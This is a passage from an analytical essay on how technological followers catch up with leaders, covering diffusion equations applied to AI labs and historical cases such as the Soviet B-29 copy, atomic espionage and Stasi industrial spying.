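Here $A_i$ is the follower's productivity and $A_F$ the frontier's. $R_i/Y_i$ is R&D as a share of the industry's value added, and both it and the productivity gap are from the previous year. $\beta$ is how much of the frontier's current growth reaches the follower at once, and $\rho$ is the direct contribution of R&D through innovation. The logarithm of $A_i/A_F$ is negative for a follower, so the minus sign turns a larger gap into faster growth. Some of this catch-up happens without any R&D ($\delta_1$), and R&D adds to it ($\delta_2$). The dots stand for an error term and constants that account for lasting differences between industries and countries and for shocks common to all of them in a given year.

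In their preferred estimates, which adjust for hours worked and workers' skills, $\rho$ is 0.42, $\delta_1$ is 0.068 and $\delta_2$ is 1.02. Raising R&D by 1 per cent of value added therefore adds 0.42 percentage points to annual productivity growth in an industry at the frontier, all of it from innovation. An industry half as productive gains another 0.71 points from faster learning, so its total gain is about 1.1 points, more than twice the gain at the frontier. Griffith and her colleagues concluded that studies of the United States, which was usually the leader, had underestimated R&D's value to society.

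The coefficients also imply that an industry that did no R&D would close about 7 per cent of the distance to its long-run position each year and would need about ten years to cover half of it. An industry with R&D at 5 per cent of value added, roughly the average for manufacturing in France, Germany and Japan, would close about 12 per cent a year and need five and a half years. The long-run position may still be some way behind the leader. The margin of error is wide, since the standard error of $\delta_2$ implies a plausible range of about 0.35 to 1.7.

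The researchers checked several ways the result might be wrong. If the data understated an industry's productivity one year but not the next, the industry would seem to have caught up. They used the gap from two years earlier to correct for such errors in a version of the model without R&D, and the speed of catch-up hardly changed. The effect of R&D remained when they added human capital, which also sped up learning, and trade, which mattered less. The journal version that Griffith and colleagues later published has the same main findings.

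The study could not rule out that firms may raise R&D because they correctly expect productivity to grow. It also compares whole industries, in which thousands of firms adopt many technologies at different times, so a single laboratory that receives one body of know-how might take much less or much more than five and a half years.

### The dispute over measurement

Griffith and her colleagues used R&D spending to represent absorptive capacity, and most economists do the same or use some measure of human capital. Harris and Yan report a consensus that neither captures the concept fully. Firms also learn by making things, as Cohen and Levinthal noted, and a factory's production experience may not show up in its research budget. Two laboratories with the same budget can differ greatly in whom they employ and how well those people communicate. It is also unclear whether R&D spending raises absorptive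 capacity or results from it, because a firm that is good at learning has more reason to invest in R&D.

Absorptive capacity can explain almost any outcome after the event, because whether a follower had it can be inferred from whether the follower caught up. Griffith and her colleagues found that R&D helps most when a follower is far behind. Leahy and Neary cite a study by Blomström and Kokko, who found that local firms learn most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them is smallest. Both findings count as support for absorptive capacity.

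They may well be compatible. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* describes models in which a country further behind the frontier gains more from each step towards it but also needs more skilled workers to take that step. The rich countries in the study by Griffith and colleagues may all have been close enough to the frontier for the larger gain to outweigh the greater need for skilled workers. But the theory rules out very little unless researchers specify beforehand how far behind a country must be for this to stop holding.

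Business researchers have tried to measure capacity directly by asking managers about it. Harris and Yan reproduce a typical questionnaire, with answers from 952 Spanish firms in 2007. Managers rated their firm against its competitors from 1 to 5 on such things as its ability to assimilate useful new technologies. These ratings are closer to the concept than a budget is, but managers may flatter their own firms. Some of the questions also partly measure success, such as one about turning knowledge into patents and another about applying knowledge to stay at the technological leading edge. A firm that scores well on these has already succeeded, so its score can hardly explain its success.

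Harris and Yan prefer official surveys that ask what firms did. The British innovation surveys of 2004 to 2014 recorded which outside sources of information a firm used, whom it cooperated with and whether it had changed its business practices. Harris and Yan used the answers to calculate a score for each firm's absorptive capacity. Capacity proved slow to build and persistent, much as Cohen and Levinthal had argued. It also substantially influenced whether firms innovated, exported and did R&D, even after Harris and Yan allowed for whether the firms had done so before. The score still depends partly on success, since a firm that is innovating has more reason to look for outside information.

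To avoid circularity, a test has to measure absorptive capacity separately from its results. Leahy and Neary consider a study by Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. She used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure the research spilling over from others. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to this outside research. Using separate data makes it harder to argue that firms were classified as innovators because they had benefited from spillovers, though the innovators could have differed from the other firms in other ways.

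None of these measures shows what people in a high-capacity organisation do differently. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 publications that cite the concept in its first two decades, but says the routines behind it are still largely unknown. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review from the same period, finds that researchers had focused on tangible outcomes and relatively neglected individuals and the design of organisations.

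The best available evidence of a follower's absorptive capacity in a single technology may be how long it took to reproduce earlier advances from published descriptions. Anyone can collect this record before a transfer takes place, so it does not depend on hindsight. Chinese AI developers have a long record of such reproductions. Such a record is still an imperfect guide to absorbing secret know-how, because the advances a leader publishes may be the easiest to explain.

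## Equations for how fast a follower catches up

Griffith and her colleagues estimated an equation in which a wider gap brings faster growth. That idea goes back to Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Nelson and Phelps thought education mattered most in jobs that keep changing, whereas economists had mostly treated it as something that makes people better at a given job. Their evidence came from American farmers. Better-educated farmers had adopted profitable innovations earlier, apparently because they could tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer who got less out of the technical journals was wise to wait until his neighbours had succeeded. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of this correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

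### A fixed share of the gap

Let $T$ be the frontier, the level of technology that would be in use if every new technique spread at once, and suppose it grows at a constant rate $\lambda$. Let $A$ be the level that the follower actually uses. Nelson and Phelps first assumed that the follower is always a fixed number of years behind, and that education ($h$) shortens this delay. They were not satisfied with this version, because the delay would then be the same however profitable the unused techniques were. In their second version, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap in each period:

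$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \Phi(h)\,(T - A)$$

The share $\Phi$ rises with education. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the follower's growth rate, which is $\Phi$ times the proportional gap $(T-A)/A$. If the follower is growing faster than the frontier, the gap narrows, and that slows the follower down. If it is growing more slowly, the gap widens and the follower speeds up. The gap stops changing when both grow at the rate $\lambda$, which happens when

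$$\frac{T-A}{A} = \frac{\lambda}{\Phi(h)}$$

Suppose the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year. If a follower closes 10 per cent of the gap each year, the frontier ends up 20 per cent above the follower's level. If it closes only 5 per cent, the frontier ends up 40 per cent above. In both cases the follower eventually grows at 2 per cent a year. Education therefore determines how far behind a follower stays, but affects its growth rate only until the percentage gap stops changing.

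The same gaps correspond to lags of about 9 and 17 years. If the frontier's growth rate doubles to 4 per cent, the better-educated follower's gap also doubles, to 40 per cent, but its lag falls slightly, to a little over 8 years. A gap can therefore widen because the leader has sped up, even if the follower has not become worse at learning.

If the frontier stops advancing, the gap shrinks towards zero. A follower that closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each year closes half the original gap in about seven years and nine-tenths in 23, but never closes it completely because it has no research of its own. A less educated follower also approaches the frontier, but more slowly. In this model, education has a lasting benefit only while technology keeps improving.

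### Followers that never catch up

In Nelson and Phelps's model, even a badly educated follower ends up growing as fast as the frontier. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, showed that this reassuring result depends on the exact form of the equation. They took the frontier to be the productivity of the leading country, $A_m$, and gave each follower some innovation of its own. A follower's growth rate is then

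$$\frac{1}{A_i}\frac{dA_i}{dt} = g_i + c_i\left(\frac{A_m}{A_i} - 1\right)$$

where $g_i$ is growth from its own innovation and $c_i$ is its rate of catching up. Both rise with the follower's human capital, which they measured by schooling. This is the exponential version. The logistic version looks almost the same:

$$\frac{1}{A_i}\frac{dA_i}{dt} = g_i + c_i\left(1 - \frac{A_i}{A_m}\right)$$

For a follower at 90 per cent of the leader's level, the bracket is 0.11 in the exponential version and 0.10 in the logistic version. At 10 per cent, the values are 9 and 0.9. In the exponential version, diffusion's contribution to growth rises without limit as a country falls further behind, so it eventually becomes large enough to stop the gap from widening. In the logistic version, the bracket can never exceed 1, so a follower whose $g_i + c_i$ is less than the leader's growth rate $g_m$ will keep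 falling further behind.

The table shows where a follower ends up if the leader grows by 2 per cent a year and the follower's own innovation adds 0.5 per cent.

| Catch-up rate ($c_i$) | Final level, exponential | Final level, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 80% of the leader | 75% of the leader |
| 3% a year | 67% | 50% |
| 1% a year | 40% | Falls towards zero |

The choice between the two versions depends on what imitation costs a country that is far behind. In a draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) derived both from a model in which imitation gets more expensive as the follower approaches the leader. The exponential version follows if imitation becomes almost free for a very backward country, and the logistic version follows if the cost never drops below a floor, which is higher where people have less education. The second assumption seems more realistic, because a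 much more advanced technology may be hard to understand or may suit a country with much more capital per worker.

In a draft paper, Benhabib and Spiegel tested the equations on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using total factor productivity and the average schooling of people over 25. They estimated a general equation with an extra exponent, which equals −1 in the exponential version and 1 in the logistic version. A positive exponent means that a country can fall behind permanently. Their main estimates, 2.3 and 3.2, had wide margins of error. Both were compatible with 1 but differed from zero only at the 10 per cent significance level, so the data favour the logistic version only tentatively.

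Benhabib and Spiegel calculated from the second of these estimates that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow faster than the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

This is less impressive than it looks, because 29 of the 56 followers above the threshold also lost ground to the United States, according to the draft's table of growth rates. (The draft's text gives the number of countries that outgrew the United States as 49, but the table shows only 32.) Some of the 29, such as Switzerland and Canada, had started close to the American level and had little left to catch up. Very low schooling was still a bad sign, but passing the threshold did not guarantee catching up. The schooling threshold ranged from 1.29 to 2.75 years, depending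 on the equation's specification.

By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling because Americans had become better educated, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. A lack of basic schooling now keeps hardly any country from catching up. The threshold for a single advanced technology could be much higher, and it might depend more on specialists and machines than on years of schooling.

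### How long adoption has taken

One advantage of the fixed delay that Nelson and Phelps set aside is that economists can measure something like it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies of the past two centuries, from steamships to the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

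Nobody recorded most of these adoption dates, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the shape of the later growth. Use of a technology tends to rise steeply when it is new to a country and then more gently. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, and differences in income don't explain this, the country with the steeper curve probably started later. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. For nearly a third of country-technology pairs, the method gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded these results.

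Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another was adopted 4.3 years faster, and this acceleration began long before the digital age. A country catches up at different speeds in different technologies. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for only 18 per cent.

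*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) later applied the same approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Lags averaged 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Developing economies used the technologies they had adopted only about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies did.

All these figures measure when people start to use a technology, which can be long before anyone in the country can make it. A country that imports all its mobile phones still counts as an adopter. The lags are therefore a poor guide to how long a follower needs to match a leader's engineering. Applying one technology's catch-up rate to another also requires a good reason.

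### A follower in AI

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan applied the same kind of equation to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + dG$$

Here $G$ is the capability gap, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and $d$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (This $d$ is unrelated to the difficulty of learning in Dreyfus's formula.) If $a$ were zero, the equation would be Nelson and Phelps's.

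It is convenient to measure capability in months of the leader's normal progress, so that the leader's speed $v$ is 1. Take a follower with $a = 0.2$ and $d = 0.133$. Working alone, it would need five months to do what the leader does in one. It also learns 13.3 per cent of whatever separates it from the leader each month. (The industries that Griffith and her colleagues studied closed between 7 and 12 per cent a year.)

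While both are moving, the leader adds $v$ to the gap each month and the follower removes $a + dG$. The gap stops changing when these are equal, which gives a standing gap of

$$G^* = \frac{v - a}{d} = \frac{1 - 0.2}{0.133} = 6$$

The follower therefore stays six months behind. If the gap grew to eight months, the follower's speed would rise to about 1.27, and if it shrank to four, the speed would drop to 0.73. In either case the gap would return to six months.

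Now suppose that the leader stops. The gap then shrinks at the speed $a + dG$, which itself falls as the gap closes. Adding the constant $a/d$ to the gap gives a quantity that simply shrinks by the same proportion in every period, so the gap after $t$ months is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{d}\right)e^{-dt} - \frac{a}{d}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stopped. Setting this to zero and solving for $t$ gives the catch-up time:

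$$T^* = \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1 + \frac{dG_0}{a}\right) = \frac{\ln 5}{0.133} \approx 12 \text{ months}$$

The follower was only six months behind, but it takes twice as long to draw level.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's speed | Of which diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

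The follower closes the first half of the gap in under four months but takes more than eight to close the second half. It slows because diffusion, which supplies four-fifths of its initial speed, fades as the gap closes. By the end, the follower advances only through its own research, at a fifth of its original speed.

The ratio of catch-up time to the lag depends only on the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. With no diffusion, the two times are equal. Catch-up takes about 1.4 times as long as the lag if diffusion supplies half of the progress, and about 2.6 times as long if it supplies 90 per cent.

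For a follower at its standing gap, the catch-up time simplifies to $\ln(v/a)/d$. Both the standing gap and the catch-up time are then inversely proportional to $d$, so doubling $d$ halves the gap to 3 months and the catch-up time to 6 months.

If the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping, the standing gap shrinks from 6 to 2.25 months of progress at the leader's original speed. If the leader becomes slower than the follower's own research, the follower will eventually overtake it. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 13.5 months of progress at the original speed, which is a lag of less than seven months at the new pace. However fast the leader goes, the lag settles below $1/d$, or 7.5 months in this example. The Nelson-Phelps model has the same effect. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the follower could fall much further behind in capability while the published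 lag hardly changes.

### Where the 12 months comes from

Nobody has measured $a$ or $d$ for any AI developer. Gan looked for values that would produce a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. He took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which had based them on judgment. Because the 12 months was an input, the equation cannot be evidence that catch-up takes that long.

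The share of the follower's progress that diffusion must supply is very sensitive to these judgments. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share is 80 per cent if the lag is six months, 94 per cent if it is four and 58 per cent if it is eight. The lag alone gives only an upper limit on $d$. If Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models is a standing gap, $d$ is at most about 14 per cent a month, and it could be far lower if the Chinese developers' own research is strong.

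Gan's full model adds to the equation above. Compute doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research, so the follower's own progress accelerates. When this model is fitted to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so a laboratory could reach the follower's pace with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute.

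That seems very low for a serious national effort. If the follower's own research is stronger, it must be relying less on diffusion to stay six months behind, and it will catch up sooner when the leader stops. In the simple version, raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.5 while keeping the lag at six months cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. (With the leader's compute and no diffusion at all, Gan's follower needs 4.4 months.)

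Catch-up time also falls as the stock of chips grows. Suppose that both countries pause but keep adding compute, and that the follower then secretly resumes. In Gan's calibration, it would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but the follower's own research would be faster the later it resumed.

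Gan's equation also assumes that diffusion stays proportional to the gap, however wide the gap becomes. In this respect it resembles the exponential version, in which no follower is ever too far behind to learn. The assumption is probably harmless for a follower a few months behind, which can understand nearly all of the leader's papers. It could fail if the leader pulled far ahead, particularly if the newest methods needed more compute than the follower had. Diffusion might then weaken as the gap widened, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic version.

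### A single gift and a steady flow

In these equations, the effect of a transfer of know-how on the follower's position depends heavily on whether the transfer continues. Suppose the leader discloses a batch of research that moves the follower from six months behind to four, and then shares nothing more. The follower's own research is no faster than before, and it still learns 13.3 per cent of the gap each month.

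At four months behind, the follower has less left to learn, so its speed falls to 0.73 while the leader keeps moving at 1. The gap widens again, and after about five months the follower has lost half of what it gained. After a year it is 5.6 months behind. The time it takes to lose half the benefit is $\ln 2/d$, whatever the size of the gift. The equation implies that the follower would soon have learned most of the material anyway, and that the gift let it learn sooner.

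Changing $a$ or $d$ has a different kind of effect.

| Change | Gap at once | Gap in the long run | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| One disclosure worth 2 months | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Own research half as fast again ($a = 0.3$) | 6 | 5.3 | 9 |
| Diffusion half as fast again ($d = 0.2$) | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Diffusion twice as fast ($d = 0.267$) | 6 | 3 | 6 |

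If a government opened its laboratories permanently, $d$ would rise. The gap would not change on the first day, but if $d$ doubled, the follower's speed would jump from 1 to 1.8. The gap would then shrink from six months towards three, reaching four and a half in under three months. As the gap narrowed, the follower would slow to the leader's speed, and it would stay three months behind for as long as the sharing continued. If the sharing stopped and $d$ returned to its old value, the gap would widen back towards six months.

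In a growth model by the economist Nancy Stokey, policies that bring in foreign technology speed up growth much more than education subsidies do. A country that reverses these policies suffers a "lost decade" of slow growth that leaves its income permanently lower.

The distinction lies in what the transfer changes, and one event can change several things. A stolen archive of finished results would mostly narrow the gap once. If the follower also learned from the archive how to run better experiments, $a$ would rise, and that part of the benefit would last. Hiring an experienced engineer from the leader could raise both $a$ and $d$, at least for as long as the engineer's knowledge stayed current.

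The benefit of a disclosure also depends on when the follower receives it. Once the leader has stopped, it can no longer pull away, so the benefit does not shrink over time. If the follower receives the two-month disclosure just as the leader stops, it catches up about 2.3 months sooner. If the follower is already within two months of the leader, and the disclosure covers all of the remaining distance, it catches up more than six months sooner, because it would otherwise have to cover about two-thirds of that distance through its own slow research.

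If the leader stops and begins sharing on the same day, doubling $d$ at that moment shortens the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, rather than the six in the table, because the gap has had no time to shrink beforehand. The gain would probably be smaller if the follower's own research were accelerating. Gan's full model shows this for the opposite change. Halving diffusion in that model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to only 14.9, compared with more than 16 in the simple version.

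All these calculations assume that know-how improves the follower's technology as soon as it arrives. In AI, the improvement comes only with the next trained model. If that model takes several months and the leader keeps advancing, a single disclosure could lose a good part of its value before the follower benefits from it.

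## Copying without the owner's help, from the B-29 to industrial espionage

The Soviet copy of the Boeing B-29 bomber makes it unusually easy to trace the delay between obtaining know-how and benefiting from it. The Soviet engineers had three complete aircraft and no help from Boeing, and historians know the dates of nearly every step.

### The Soviet B-29

By the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft but only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* reports that the United States, then an ally, had refused several Soviet requests for B-29s before one ran into trouble after a raid on Manchuria and landed at Vladivostok on 29 July 1944. Two more landed there later that year. The Soviet Union, which was still at peace with Japan, kept all three. A fourth crashed nearby and supplied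 spare parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

Soviet pilots began test-flying the B-29 in January 1945, and the head of the navy reported that much of its technology was beyond Soviet industry. In June, Stalin ordered an exact copy within two years. He gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, a designer he had jailed in the 1930s, and cancelled the heavy bomber that Tupolev had been designing since January. Tupolev was reluctant because he thought his own design could beat the B-29 in range and payload, but his design was behind schedule and still lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

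Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others, and each would take time. Exact copying also meant that the engineers did not need to know why the design worked. Szulanski found that transfers within companies often fail because nobody can say why a practice works.

Tupolev's team took one bomber apart in a Moscow hangar, kept the second on the ground for reference and went on flying the third. They measured, weighed and photographed each piece and analysed what it was made of. A thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings from the roughly 105,000 parts. Tupolev then spread the work over 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. He had every ministry involved name an official who would answer to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief, for late or shoddy parts.

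Soviet engineers soon found that they could not copy the B-29 exactly. Its aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. Thicker sheet would add weight and thinner sheet might be too weak, so the engineers had to calculate how much strength each part needed. They used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, and the finished aircraft weighed only one per cent more than the original.

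Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were also difficult, because Soviet industry did not make the same ones. The gun system looked even harder to copy. Gunners sat in a pressurised cabin and aimed remote turrets through analogue computers. Tupolev was amazed when his suppliers managed to reproduce it. He chose a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's, since Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the same American firm for years and could adapt what they knew. No Soviet factory could make the oversized tyres, so the government sent agents to the West to buy them as war surplus.

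A complete aircraft shows many details that a drawing leaves out, such as how far apart two parts should be, which the builders of the TEA laser had been unable to work out. Distillation also works from a finished product, in this case a model's outputs. But an aircraft does not show how to manufacture its parts. Soviet industry could fill that gap quickly where it already had a related skill, as with engines, but it had to buy tyres because it had no such skill to draw on.

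| Date | Step | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Stalin orders the copy | 0 |
| Late summer 1946 | Full-scale mock-up ready | About 14 |
| February 1947 | First aircraft leaves the factory | 20 |
| May 1947 | First flight | 23 |
| 1948–49 | Bomber becomes truly operational | 30–54 |
| October 1951 | Bomber drops an atomic bomb in a test | 76 |

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew after two years. Writers usually give this as the time the copying took, but the early aircraft still had runaway propellers, failing de-icing equipment and landing gear that would not always extend. Their engines overheated and sometimes caught fire, as those of the first B-29s had. The Soviet Union eventually built about 850 Tu-4s.

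Copying the B-29 saved perhaps two to four years, based on Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, which says the Soviet long-range bomber force had not expected a new heavy bomber of its own before the early 1950s. Tupolev's cancelled design might have arrived sooner if it had had the same 900 factories and Beria behind it, although new designs also tend to fall behind schedule.

The B-29 had first flown in combat in June 1944, so the Tu-4 entered service four or five years after the aircraft it copied. By then the United States was already moving to newer bombers, and matching the B-29 did not close the gap. The much larger B-36 reached the American air force in 1948, and the jet-powered B-47 had already flown. The Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way mission, and American losses of B-29s in the Korean War confirmed that the type was obsolete. The Soviet Union was dismantling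 its Tu-4s by 1954.

The longer-lasting gain may have been in industry. Factories taught thousands of workers new skills and learned to make materials and instruments they had never made before. In the space programme, Sergei Korolev later held ministries responsible the way Tupolev had. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the project with modernising the whole aircraft industry, down to the smallest supplier. In terms of the catch-up equation, the copy narrowed the gap once but also sped up the follower's own work. Nobody has measured the second effect, and Soviet aviation technology remained inferior, according to Smithsonian magazine.

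### What the atomic spies saved

With the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had a stolen description but no sample, and it had physicists who could understand the description. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, the historian David Holloway says that by 1941 Soviet researchers had worked out for themselves that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Two refugee physicists in Britain had shown only a year earlier that the amount was kilograms, not tons.

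The spies began delivering early, and one of the first important documents was a British committee's report that an atomic bomb was feasible. It almost certainly came from the British official John Cairncross, according to The New York Review of Books. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several others later described the American project in detail. For some time the Soviet leadership gave this intelligence little weight. According to a review of Holloway's work in The Independent, Beria feared that it was a trick to make the country waste its resources, and the doubts lasted until the bombing of Hiroshima.

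Secrecy also slowed use of the material. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's account, he would propose a promising line of research or mention an idea in a seminar, and the others would then do the work independently. This must have used up some of the time the theft had saved, although the scientists presumably understood the results better because they had obtained them themselves.

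Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project range from six months to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites that range for Fuchs alone. The Federation of American Scientists gave about two years for all the spies together, "according to some estimates". In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), a writer who had talked to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov considered two years a large saving because the Americans had taken only three to build their bomb. In 1946, American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but the test came in August 1949.

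These estimates are judgments, and nobody has shown a calculation behind them. Even the largest implies only a moderate saving. The project took four years from 1945, so if the spies saved two years, it took about two-thirds as long as it would have without them. Mansfield and his colleagues found almost the same average ratio for firms that legally imitated ordinary commercial products.

The saving was not larger partly because the project needed much more than a design. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* lists what had to exist first, including an experimental reactor, a production reactor, a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel and a supply of uranium metal. These steps come largely in sequence, because a reactor cannot start without uranium and the extraction plant needs fuel from a reactor that has already run. A review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*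 mentions a shortage of uranium in Russia, and according to Kirkus Reviews, hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in the uranium mines and elsewhere on the project.

The evidence that uranium and construction limited the speed of the Soviet project is indirect, but it fits the dates. The Soviet Union had a description of a working bomb, yet took a year longer to build one than the United States had taken without a description. If the physicists would have had to wait for plutonium anyway, the stolen papers could have saved them a great deal of work without making the test much earlier.

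That may also explain a quarrel in the 1990s, when former intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists were furious and published the secret record. They agreed that the material had kept them from following false trails, but said it had left many questions for them to answer themselves. Both accounts can be true, because avoiding a false trail saves effort but shortens a project only if that work was holding it up.

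### Twenty years of East German spying

Conclusions from single cases like these depend on a guess about what would have happened without the copying. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared many industries over two decades. They used an electronic record, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West sent to the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security.

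The database, described in a working-paper version (Glitz and Meyersson 2017), contains 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators tagged each item with keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". IBM was the 29th most frequent keyword. Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds of the items they could place concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

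They then tested whether industries that received more stolen information later gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity. They controlled for the initial productivity gap and for both countries' own research, measured by patent applications because no consistent spending figures exist. An inflow one standard deviation larger was associated with a narrowing of the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

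The Stasi might have spied most for industries that were about to improve anyway. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were in place at the start of the period, before anyone knew which industries would later do well. They also used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if it had helped only East Germany.

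The published version estimates that, without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry at a third of the West German level would have fallen to about 29 per cent of it. The working paper had found a much smaller overall effect, estimating that the gap of 189 per cent would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. In electronics, where the Stasi had focused its efforts, the working paper estimated that the gap would have been 562 per cent without the espionage, instead of 416 per cent.

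All this information kept East Germany from falling further behind but did not bring it close to the West. This may be partly because most of the items were worth little. A few high-quality ones accounted for most of the benefit, and the median informant supplied only four items in a career. Getting the right item could also be slow. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Useful deliveries arrived between May and September 1988 and only partly met the request.

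The information helped industries most when they were already closer to the West German level. This agrees with Blomström and Kokko's finding about local firms but not with the finding of Griffith and her colleagues, who studied only industries in rich countries. East German industry was on average so far behind that its weakest branches may have been past the point where a wider gap still helps.

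Industries that received more stolen technology also patented less, which Glitz and Meyersson interpret as espionage crowding out ordinary research. But patenting could have fallen by more than research did, since a firm can hardly patent what it has copied. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already judged the programme a failure, arguing that secrecy harms science and that money spent on stealing was not available for inventing. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, because productivity rose on balance.

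If the crowding out was real, it matters for catch-up time. The follower in the simple AI model has a standing gap of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12. If espionage makes diffusion 50% faster but halves the follower's own research, the standing gap shrinks to 4.5 months. Catch-up time, however, only falls to about 11.5 months, when it would have fallen to 8 with research intact. A follower that steals instead of doing research can therefore get closer to the leader but still need almost as long to close the remaining gap on its own.

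### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that the advantage of backwardness has shrunk greatly in weapons, partly because weapons have become more complex. By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Every component can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. Copying therefore takes a more specialised industrial base than it once did, and more of the necessary knowledge is tacit and spread over thousands of people.

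In many cases, stolen information or documents were not enough to reproduce a technology. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how to make quieter submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States had trouble remaking a material for its own nuclear warheads because few records survived and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

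Their first main case is the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete when Britain commissioned it in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years. German yards had known of the concept since 1903 but kept to older designs until late 1905, much as Beria later withheld his spies' reports. Once they began, they caught up in turbines and in the instruments that aimed the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

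The second case is the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. Chinese hackers had taken some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China had obtained the wreck of an older American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia. It had also bought or licensed much foreign technology. Yet the J-20 took about twenty years from the start of the program to service in 2017, roughly as long as its American counterpart, the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, with features that made it easier to detect and engines that could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the advanced engine meant for the J-20 still had serious faults, and one exploded in a ground test.

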